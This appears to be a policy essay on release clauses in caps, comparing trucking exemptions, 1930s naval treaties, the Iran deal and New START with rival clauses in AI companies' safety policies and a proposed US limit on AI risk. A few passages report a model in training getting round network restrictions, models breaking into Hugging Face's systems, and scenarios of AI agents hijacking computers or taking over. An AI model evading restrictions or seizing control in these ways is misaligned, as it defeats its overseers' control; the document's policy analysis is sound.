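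The release also suits the way crash risk grows. If 1,000 trucks run under an exemption, the expected number of crashes is roughly ten times that for 100 trucks. One crash can kill several people, but it doesn't cause the next. Officials can therefore weigh the likely deaths on the road against the likely deaths from supply shortages, and shorten the exemption if they have misjudged. This risk looks more like Weitzman's case of flat benefits than like a threshold.

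During the pandemic, one such release lasted about 31 months. On 13 March 2020 FMCSA declared a national emergency exemption for trucks carrying medical supplies, food for shops and other essential goods. The regulation limited the exemption to 30 days but let the agency extend it. FMCSA extended it repeatedly, changed the list of goods several times, and let it end only in October 2022. In the later extensions, it required companies using the exemption to report their use each month.

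The limits would return unless officials extended the exemption, and they kept extending it for two and a half years. Officials who let it lapse risked blame for an empty shelf or a late vaccine delivery, while an extra crash caused by fatigue would be hard to trace to an extension. An AI regulator could face the same imbalance if releasing a cap brought visible benefits and the added risk was hard to see.

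Total truck crashes and deaths in those years are weak evidence of how much harm the exemption did, because they combine exempt trips with ordinary ones and because the pandemic also changed traffic, driving speeds and the amount of freight on the road. A good test would compare the crash rates of exempt and ordinary trips of similar length, at similar times and on similar roads.

FMCSA narrowed the release in a rule issued in October 2023 and effective that December. Previously, any regional emergency suspended many safety rules for up to 30 days, including those on vehicle inspections and drivers' qualifications. Now a declaration by a governor or by FMCSA suspends only the limits on drivers' hours, for up to 14 days unless the agency extends the suspension. A declaration by the president still brings the wider exemption for up to 30 days. The agency reasoned that relief should match the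 emergency, and that many of the suspended rules did not directly affect whether a driver could deliver aid.

When FMCSA proposed the change in December 2022, it said that conditions caused by market forces, such as driver shortages, inflation or changes in freight rates, should not count as an emergency unless they immediately threatened human life. That is very close to rejecting a price trigger. A tired driver is no safer when freight is expensive, even though trucking companies then have a strong reason to want longer hours.

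An AI cap could use a similar exemption, for instance to let a laboratory use more compute for vaccine design during an epidemic while the limit still applied to everyone else. Such an exemption would be harder to keep temporary. A truck driver's long shift ends when the supplies arrive, but a model trained during the emergency would still exist afterwards, and the laboratory or anyone who copied the model could use it for other purposes.

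## How have arms limits with built-in releases behaved?

Governments that limit weapons, unlike trucking regulators, have to worry that other countries will respond when they lift a limit, because each country's safety depends on what the others build. The naval treaties of the 1930s therefore had rival clauses, which let a country exceed its limits in response to what a rival built. Later nuclear agreements mostly set end dates for their limits.

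The Washington Treaty of 1922 capped the total battleship tonnage of each of its five parties, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A country that felt less secure could ask for a conference, but the countries could amend the treaty only "by mutual agreement", according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

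### The escalator clause of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. France and Italy, rivals in the Mediterranean, stayed out, and Britain didn't want to fix the size of its fleet without knowing what they would build. The negotiators added Article 21 as an afterthought to deal with this, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). It became known as the escalator clause.

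Under Article 21, a party could exceed its tonnage if it judged that new ships built by a country outside the treaty had "materially affected" its security. It had to tell the other parties how much it would add and why, but it didn't have to wait or get their consent. The others could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category of ship. If Britain raised its destroyer limit of 150,000 tons by 10%, Japan could presumably raise its own limit of 105,500 tons by 10%, or 10,550 tons. American officials disagreed about whether another country's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to build heavy ones.

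Britain invoked the clause in July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The Herald explains that European countries had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and only 27 new destroyers were due to replace 117 old ones. The United States "very reluctantly" decided to keep the same extra tonnage. Japan said it would match the British excess with destroyers and submarines.

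Britain had named only destroyers, so Article 21 didn't entitle Japan to keep extra submarines in response. American officials told Japan to invoke the clause on its own behalf. In December, *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* recorded the American position that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security as long as it used Article 21. The dispute was over 15,598 tons of old submarines. The American ambassador in London reported that the British weren't greatly alarmed (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

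Governments soon began invoking the release without pointing to shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty. That December Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that Britain would use Article 21 to keep five old cruisers. He cited "the deterioration of the general international situation", according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1936). The United States had already said it wouldn't object. Japan responded by keeping one old cruiser of 3,120 tons, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

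All these ships were in excess of tonnage limits that the three navies had to meet by 31 December 1936, the day the limits expired. The clause let the navies avoid scrapping usable ships to satisfy a treaty that was about to end. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how the clause would have worked in a building race, but it shows how loosely governments read a condition that each could judge for itself.

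### The 14-inch gun limit

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Japan had walked out of the talks in January after the others refused it a fleet as large as theirs, and Italy didn't sign either. The treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept those on the size and guns of each ship. Battleships could still displace 35,000 tons, but their guns could be no larger than 14 inches.

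That gun limit had a true release trigger. Article 4, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, raised the maximum to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept 14 inches before the treaty took effect and no later than 1 April 1937. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the trigger as a failure to ratify the treaty, but a country could have satisfied Article 4 by accepting the gun limit alone.

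Japan declined on 27 March 1937, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard (1937)). The treaty came into force that July, so the 14-inch limit never legally bound anyone.

The 14-inch limit still determined the guns of five British battleships. Britain had to order guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, according to Navy General Board. The British navy expected Japan to refuse the limit and hoped to fit 16-inch guns, but Japanese diplomats would not answer in time. Britain therefore ordered three more ships with 14-inch guns, in addition to the two it had already planned. The United States was working to a later schedule and could switch its new battleships to 16-inch guns. An earlier deadline for Japan's answer would have helped Britain, even with the rest of the clause unchanged.

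### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

The gun trigger had no effect on the size of ships. A country that wanted to build above 35,000 tons had to use Article 25, which applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits. The country had to tell the other parties what it planned and why, and they would then try to agree on the smallest possible departure from the limits. After three months, each party could depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise. Some accounts, including Navy General Board's, suggest that all parties had to consent, but the text doesn't require it.

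| Clause | What released the limit | Who judged | Waiting period | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | An outsider's new ships threatened a party's security | That party | None | Whatever the party specified |
| 1936, Article 4 | A Washington power did not accept 14-inch guns | Nobody | Until 1 April 1937 at the latest | 16 inches |
| 1936, Article 6 | Another country's cruisers threatened a party's security | That party | Only the usual notice of new ships | 10,000 tons a cruiser, up from 8,000 |
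| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship | Each party, after consultation | Three months | None, unless the parties agreed on one |

Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937. It would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, far above the threshold in Article 25, but other governments couldn't prove this. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought Article 26, on changed circumstances, would be legally safer. But on its face, that article only let countries change their annual building programmes and didn't lift the size limit.

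The British and American governments got round this by treating Japan's silence as evidence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested telling the other parties that Japan's refusal to give information left "no alternative" but to accept the reports of oversized ships. The British made the same argument in a note published on 1 April 1938, according to *Navy Strength*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Japanese naval circles replied that a weaker navy needed secrecy, and that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others exceeded 35,000 tons. By then the Yamato had been under construction for about five months.

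Inferring from Japan's silence that it was building beyond the limits was correct in this case. But the same silence would have led to the same conclusion if Japan had been hiding a weak fleet, and it did not show how far Japan had gone. Britain and the United States expected the new Japanese ships to displace at least 43,000 tons, according to Navy General Board, which was about a third below the actual figure. Edwin Layton, an American naval intelligence officer, believed the Yamato class carried 16-inch guns until he questioned a prisoner captured on Saipan in 1944, according to NavWeaps.

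The three-month wait gave Japan a chance to reassure the others. The Times saw a "bare possibility" that events would make bigger ships unnecessary, according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*. But a British minister told Parliament in July that Japan had provided no information before or during the talks (Hansard, 1938).

The talks did affect how far the limit rose. The United States at first wanted no upper limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting in April at which France warned that this would encourage other European navies to build bigger battleships and perhaps bigger ships of other kinds. France had reason to worry, because after the three months, Article 25 also let the parties exceed the limits on aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines. The British said that even a high limit was better than none. They wanted about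 40,000 tons, partly because their home dockyards couldn't take a ship more than 110 feet wide.

In May the United States said the lowest limit it could accept was 45,000 tons. When the British pressed for less, Hull replied to Kennedy that they could choose between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for every country. Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar agreement with Britain that day, and Italy joined the protocol in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). Britain also announced that for the time being it would build nothing above 40,000 tons, and hoped other European navies would do the same.

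### Did the clauses weaken the limits?

Article 21 probably helped get the 1930 limits signed. Britain accepted fixed numbers of cruisers and destroyers while France and Italy remained free to build, and it's hard to see why it would have done so without an escape clause. The limits lasted six years.

The 1938 consultation also did some good. Hull wrote that the United States had agreed to set an upper limit largely because of British arguments. The new limit restricted American designers, whose first sketches for a faster battleship had come to just over 49,000 tons.

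However, one country's release led to others. Within weeks of Britain's decision to keep its old destroyers, the United States and Japan had announced that they would also keep extra ships, and the Herald feared that a problem in the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific. In April 1938 a German newspaper argued that Germany could build 42,000-ton battleships as soon as Britain did, according to Papers Past. But the ships kept in 1936 were old, and the German argument was a pretext, because Germany had been building the Bismarck since 1936. Officially a 35,000-ton ship, it weighed more than 41,000 tons when finished.

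The order of events suggests that countries mostly used the release clauses in response to a race that had already begun. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty (US State Department, *Statement by the Secretary of State*, 1934), and its navy was already working on what became the Yamato. No one used a release clause until more than a year later. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the collapse to Japan coming to see a fleet equal to the others as a matter of status, and to governments raising naval spending to revive their economies, when they had once cut it for the same purpose. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) argues more generally that politics drives arms control and that treaties rarely create a political appetite for limits.

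There was little time to see whether the 45,000-ton limit would hold. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain used another clause to suspend all its obligations under the treaty, which was due to run until the end of 1942.

### What an escape should cost

A government that can judge its own need for an escape has a reason to exaggerate that need. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low, but each faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries and cannot see how much pressure the other faces.

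An escape clause in a trade agreement lets a government under severe pressure raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and then go back to cooperating. Without the clause, the government breaks the agreement and the other government retaliates. The penalty has to be low enough that a government in real trouble would rather accept it than break the agreement, but high enough to discourage routine use.

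Suppose a treaty lasts ten years. Exceeding the limit would be worth £1 million to a government in each of eight ordinary years, £6 million in one difficult year and £20 million in one crisis year. Each year over the limit does £5 million of harm to the other party.

| Charge for each use | Years used | Gain before the charge | Harm to the other party | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | £34 million | £50 million | −£16 million |
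| £5 million | 2 | £26 million | £10 million | +£16 million |
| £25 million | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If the charge is £5 million, equal to the harm, the government will use the escape only in the two years when it is worth more than it costs. If the money goes to the other party, that party loses nothing. If the charge is £25 million, the government might break the treaty in the crisis instead, if it expected that to cost less than £20 million. With a suitable charge, nobody has to verify what the government says about its needs, because a government that doesn't need the escape won't pay for it.

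The naval clauses put little burden on a country that invoked them. It had to state its reasons openly, and the other parties could match its increase. The threat of matching deters a country only if it fears those parties. Extra American destroyers did Britain no harm in 1936, because Britain was worried about submarines in Europe. But Japan was worried about the American fleet, so an equal American increase could have cancelled any Japanese gain.

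A charge also seems unfair when an outsider has caused the problem. If France had doubled its submarine fleet in 1931, Britain would have objected to a charge for responding, and might have refused to sign a treaty that required one. A charge is most useful where other parties can't check the reason for an escape, such as when a government cites pressure from its own industries. An outsider's shipbuilding is easier to check, at least in principle. But Japan kept its shipbuilding secret in 1938, so Article 25 had neither good evidence nor a charge to prevent misuse.

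The model also fits warships poorly because building a battleship is harder to reverse than raising a tariff, which a government can lower again when the pressure passes. A battleship takes years to build, and the 1936 treaty didn't count one as old until 26 years after its completion. Article 25 didn't require countries to return to the old limit, and let departures continue for the rest of the treaty.

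### Limits that end on a date

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why governments give treaties an end date instead of, or as well as, an escape clause. An escape clause suits a temporary shock, after which the country returns to the same terms. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos argues that an end date suits lasting uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement, because governments can sign for a limited time, learn who gains and then renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) tested this on a random sample of treaties and found that governments tend to choose a limited duration when they face this uncertainty.

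One of her examples is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, didn't want to renounce them permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. The treaty therefore required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The date gave them a chance to reconsider the treaty and keep it if they wanted to.

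The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 set several dates on which limits would expire. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its enrichment of uranium, which makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. In return, the other countries lifted sanctions.

| Date set by the deal | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The United Nations arms embargo |
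| October 2023 | United Nations restrictions on missiles |
| October 2025 | The special procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions |
| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) at the main plant |
| January 2031 | The limits of 3.67% enrichment and a 300-kilogram stockpile |

The arms and missile restrictions could have ended sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The enrichment limits expired on fixed dates, whatever the agency found. Critics objected that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build a large programme. Supporters replied that 15 years of limits were better than none, and that some inspections would continue afterwards.

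The Iran nuclear deal broke down before most of its limits were due to end. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and was enriching to 60% by April 2021, much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran had been breaking the centrifuge limit for years by the time it was due to end.

The procedure for restoring sanctions, usually called snapback, worked like a release trigger in reverse. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council didn't pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they came back. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block the resolution to keep the old ones lifted, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran.

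Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint against Iran on 28 August 2025 and offered to delay the return of sanctions if it resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. A resolution to keep sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

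The expiry date had a lot to do with the timing, because the three governments would have lost the procedure on 18 October. Iran had said in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, which helps to explain why the Europeans held back for six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

Countries have disputed whether snapback was used validly, even though the procedure is automatic. When the United States tried to use it in August 2020, most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China again rejected the result as invalid. Snapback restored the penalties but not, in practice, the 3.67% limit on enrichment. The restored UN resolutions order Iran to stop enriching altogether, which is stricter than the deal was, but Iran had ignored the same orders before 2015.

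New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a simpler end date. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once by up to five. They extended it in early February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and said it would stay within the numerical limits.

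New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its limits ended without either country having to show that it needed more warheads or that the other had broken them. The only extension had been used, so keeping binding limits would have required a new agreement, and a new treaty would have required the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. In September 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had signed nothing when the treaty expired.

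## Should an AI cap be released when a rival goes ahead?

Several AI companies have clauses about rivals in their safety policies. Governments negotiated the naval clauses of the 1930s with each other, but a company writes its clause alone and can change it at any time.

The policies mostly cap deployment. A company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a stated level, the company promises to hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. None of the clauses about rivals is strictly a release trigger, because someone at the company has to decide to use it.

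### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. OpenAI must halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified those safeguards.

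The rival clause applies when another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability, on four conditions.

- It must "rigorously confirm" what the other company has done.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
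- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must stay more protective than the other company and share information that shows this.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and doesn't have to wait for the group. The board can reverse the decision. No outsider has to agree that the rival did what OpenAI believes it did, which matters most when the rival hasn't released the model. OpenAI announced the policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which mentioned only public releases, but the policy also covers unreleased models.

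Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The policy doesn't apply the four conditions to that step, so a dangerous release elsewhere could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to acknowledge this publicly.

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new policy divided AI safety experts, and Fortune reports that some criticism focused on the rival clause.

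OpenAI is now rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation, monitoring and training, none of which relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor. It gives no new wording for the rival clause. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it released a Critical model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

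### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has relaxed its position on rivals in stages. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted governments first. Under the October 2024 version, if another developer passed a danger level, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

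Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reverses OpenAI's default when a rival's progress is unknown. OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place because it can't confirm that the clause applies, whereas Anthropic becomes less likely to pause because it can't be sure that it is far enough ahead.

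GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy also begins with safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations rely more on disclosure. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Risk Reports and has rules for redacting them and for outside review. It keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop commitments other developers didn't share. He also accepted that people could easily have believed the company had committed to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion cited an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay a model if necessary, and thought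 it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if everyone else did. A release condition that few people notice can mislead the public and competitors who are deciding how much restraint to show.

Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest of the three. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* made the company's adoption of the listed measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

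| | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loosens the policy | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lack of a significant lead | Other developers not adopting similar measures |
| Who judges | The chief executive, subject to the board | Anthropic | Google's internal councils |
| What the company discloses | The change, and evidence that it is still stricter than the rival | Risk Reports, with redactions | Serious unmitigated risks, to governments |
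| What protection remains | More than the rival has | The plans in its safety roadmap | No stated minimum |

A company that uses its release clause still has to obey the law, however careless its competitors are. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

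### The argument for following a rival

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research, since much of that work needs the most capable models.

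Safeguards do use up resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to build a better model.

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are racing to build the same powerful system. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful one finishes first and 20% if the careless one does. With strict safeguards, the careful developer has only a 20% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 18%. It can raise that chance to 70% by relaxing the safeguards, but this makes its own system more dangerous.

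If the danger from the developer's own system rises from 10% to 14%, the overall risk falls to 15.8%, so relaxing the safeguards is worthwhile. If the danger rises to 18%, the overall risk is 18.6%, slightly higher than before. The break-even point is about 17%. A developer whose system carried an 18% risk would still be more protective than its rival, so it could meet OpenAI's fourth condition while making the world less safe.

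The argument also depends on the developer using the clause being more careful than its rival, which every company in a race can believe about itself.

Supporters of release also argue that a softer rule might produce more honest test results, whoever wins the race. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had reached a dangerous level could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. GovAI reports Anthropic's view that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached such a level.

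Developers have managed short pauses alone. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These pauses suggest that a developer can stop for a week or two even without a promise from competitors. They are weak evidence about a six-month pause, during which a company could lose its lead.

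### How one clause can set off the next

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are AI companies that each test a new model for 12 weeks before release. All three have the same rival clause. A company may cut its testing to one week more than its least careful rival's if that rival seems to test for at least four weeks less than the company does. But no company can see all of a rival's testing, and each underestimates it by three weeks.

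At first each company thinks the others test for nine weeks. The gap is only three weeks, so nobody can use the clause. Then Ash releases a minor model after ten weeks for ordinary business reasons.

| Step | Company | Lowest testing time it thinks a rival has | Change in its own testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Not relevant | 12 weeks to 10 |
| 2 | Birch | 7 weeks (Ash) | 12 weeks to 8 |
| 3 | Cedar | 5 weeks (Birch) | 12 weeks to 6 |
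| 4 | Ash | 3 weeks (Cedar) | 10 weeks to 4 |
| 5 | Birch | 1 week (Ash) | 8 weeks to 2 |

Each company has followed its policy, and each thought when it made its cut that it was still testing for longer than its rivals. Yet a two-week change at Ash has led to total cuts of six to ten weeks.

The chain depends on the companies' mistakes about each other. If all three had published their testing times from the start, Birch would have seen a gap of two weeks and done nothing. If they publish only after Birch's first cut, the damage is smaller than in the table. Cedar sees that Birch tests for eight weeks and cuts its own testing to nine. Ash, at ten weeks, is too close to the others to use its clause, so the chain stops. Birch now knows that it misjudged Ash, but the clause doesn't require it to go back to 12 weeks.

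A requirement to confirm the facts, like OpenAI's, might have stopped Birch at step 2. It would have done less to prevent Cedar's later cut, because a public announcement from Birch would have been all the proof Cedar needed. Something similar happened in 1936, when Britain's decision to keep old destroyers led the United States and Japan to keep extra ships.

Companies can also match each other's restraint. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI began embedded assessments with four outside organisations, including the testing groups METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Lifland and colleagues think that risk assessments everyone trusted could let companies reduce risks step by step, each responding to the others. They also warn that one company could defect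 and cause the others to resume racing.

### Misjudging the rival

A clause that releases a company from its cap when a rival goes ahead gives the company a reason to overstate the danger of the rival's model, just as a rule that restricts a company after dangerous test results gives it a reason to understate the danger of its own. The company gains more freedom if it concludes that a competitor has a dangerous model and weak safeguards, and the competitor's secrecy makes that conclusion hard to disprove.

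Even an honest company would often be wrong when it concluded that a rival had exceeded the limit. Suppose it checks on a rival 100 times, and the rival has exceeded the limit in ten of those cases. If the company's evidence is right 90% of the time, it detects nine of the ten breaches but also raises nine false alarms in the other 90 cases. Half of its 18 alarms are therefore false, and a clause that relied on them would lower safeguards by mistake half the times it was triggered. Requiring stronger proof would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real breach.

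Governments have overestimated their rivals even with far better sources than a company has. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and fear of a "missile gap" helped justify a large American build-up. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers based on satellite photographs.

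### When a rival's carelessness matters

A company's safeguards can reduce the combined risk nearly as much when its competitor is careless as when its competitor is careful. Suppose a careless competitor has a 5% chance each year of losing control of its model, and the company has an independent chance of 1% if it keeps its safeguards and 5% if it drops them. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 5.95% if the company keeps its safeguards and 9.75% if it drops them, an increase of 3.8 percentage points. If the competitor were careful too, with a risk of 1%, dropping the safeguards would add 3.96 points.

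A rival clause makes more sense when the cap is meant to prevent deliberate misuse. If criminals can already get instructions for an attack from one company's unguarded model, refusing the same request elsewhere will stop few of them. OpenAI relies on this point in its policy when it says that a rival's conduct could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. But the rival's model has to be about as capable as the capped one and as easy to obtain. Criminals can't use a model that a rival has built but not released unless they steal it.

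A better clause might let a company relax its safeguards against misuse but never those that keep a model under control. OpenAI's policy treats the two kinds separately elsewhere, but its clause on rivals covers both. That clause also limits increases in overall risk, which offers some protection, but a company could lower its safeguards in several small steps, none of which seems to raise risk meaningfully on its own.

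### Should the United States speed up if China does?

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who work on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, proposed a limit with a rival clause in which the rival is a country, China. They said the US government should eventually limit how much risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control each AI company may run, with independent assessors estimating the risk. The government would set the limit at a level it could achieve without China's help. It could then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China accelerated.

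For illustration, they suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover by AI systems, and that their scheme could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. With three leading companies, they put the average limit on each company's risk at roughly 1% a month. If the companies' risks are independent, that limit allows a total risk of 42% over 18 months. Relaxing it by just one percentage point, to 2% a month, would allow 66%, which could give up most of the reduction from 75%.

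The proposal doesn't define Chinese acceleration, so officials would have to interpret this release condition. The most obvious measure is the American lead, which Lifland and colleagues put at about four to eight months. Suppose the United States stopped advancing its models and planned to resume when its lead fell to three months. If officials thought the lead was four months when it was actually eight, they would resume after China had gained only one month. If they thought it was eight when it was four, China would catch up before they resumed.

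The lead might last longer than those figures suggest. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from using American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers are now four to eight months behind, so on these estimates they would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the speed they now need to keep the gap from growing.

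The main reply to the claim that an American limit would simply hand the lead to China is that it would also slow the companies that copy American ones. The proposal estimates that a limit in the United States alone would gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades. These estimates are tentative, since the proposal was written in less than a week by people who support a slowdown.

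If China does depend on American models, releasing the cap could make the race closer, because American companies would build better models for Chinese companies to copy or steal. Lifland and colleagues say American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined government. They think slowing progress while urgently improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead. Releasing an AI cap might therefore strengthen the rival whose progress triggered the release, whereas a coffee shortage eased when exporters shipped more coffee.

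### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Constantin, Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not stopping development. He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

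Amodei also asked the US government to help competitors coordinate on safety by mediating their talks or allowing a narrow antitrust exception. Companies that agree to slow their products down risk breaking antitrust law. With an exception, they could adopt a common limit, and each would have less need for a clause that releases its cap when a rival goes ahead.

That would not bind Chinese companies. On 14 September, Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown because America had to stay ahead of China. Amodei himself conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify. Meanwhile, China's president, Xi Jinping, was promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi.

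A rival clause addresses part of Trump's objection, because it would let American companies speed up before China overtook them. But a government that regards any reduction in the lead as a loss would want to prevent the cap from starting at all, so the promise of a release would do little to win its support.

The dispute is partly about how much of China's progress depends on American models. If most of it does, the first response to a shrinking lead should be to stop the copying and theft, because releasing the cap would give Chinese companies more to take. If Chinese developers are advancing mainly through their own research, better American security would do little to slow them, and the case for relaxing the cap would be stronger.

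## What could a release trigger for AI measure?

A Chinese advance might persuade the US government to loosen a cap, but it wouldn't be evidence that American models had become safer. A release meant to depend on how dangerous AI is therefore needs a different trigger. In July 2026, Finke compared possible triggers for a hypothetical limit on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries.

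### Finke's criteria and ratings

Finke judges each release condition by four criteria.

- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it early and opponents of AI try to block it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition holds, and all the parties trust the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty: each state keeps enough freedom that it isn't tempted to break the agreement.
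- Precedent: earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

| Release condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
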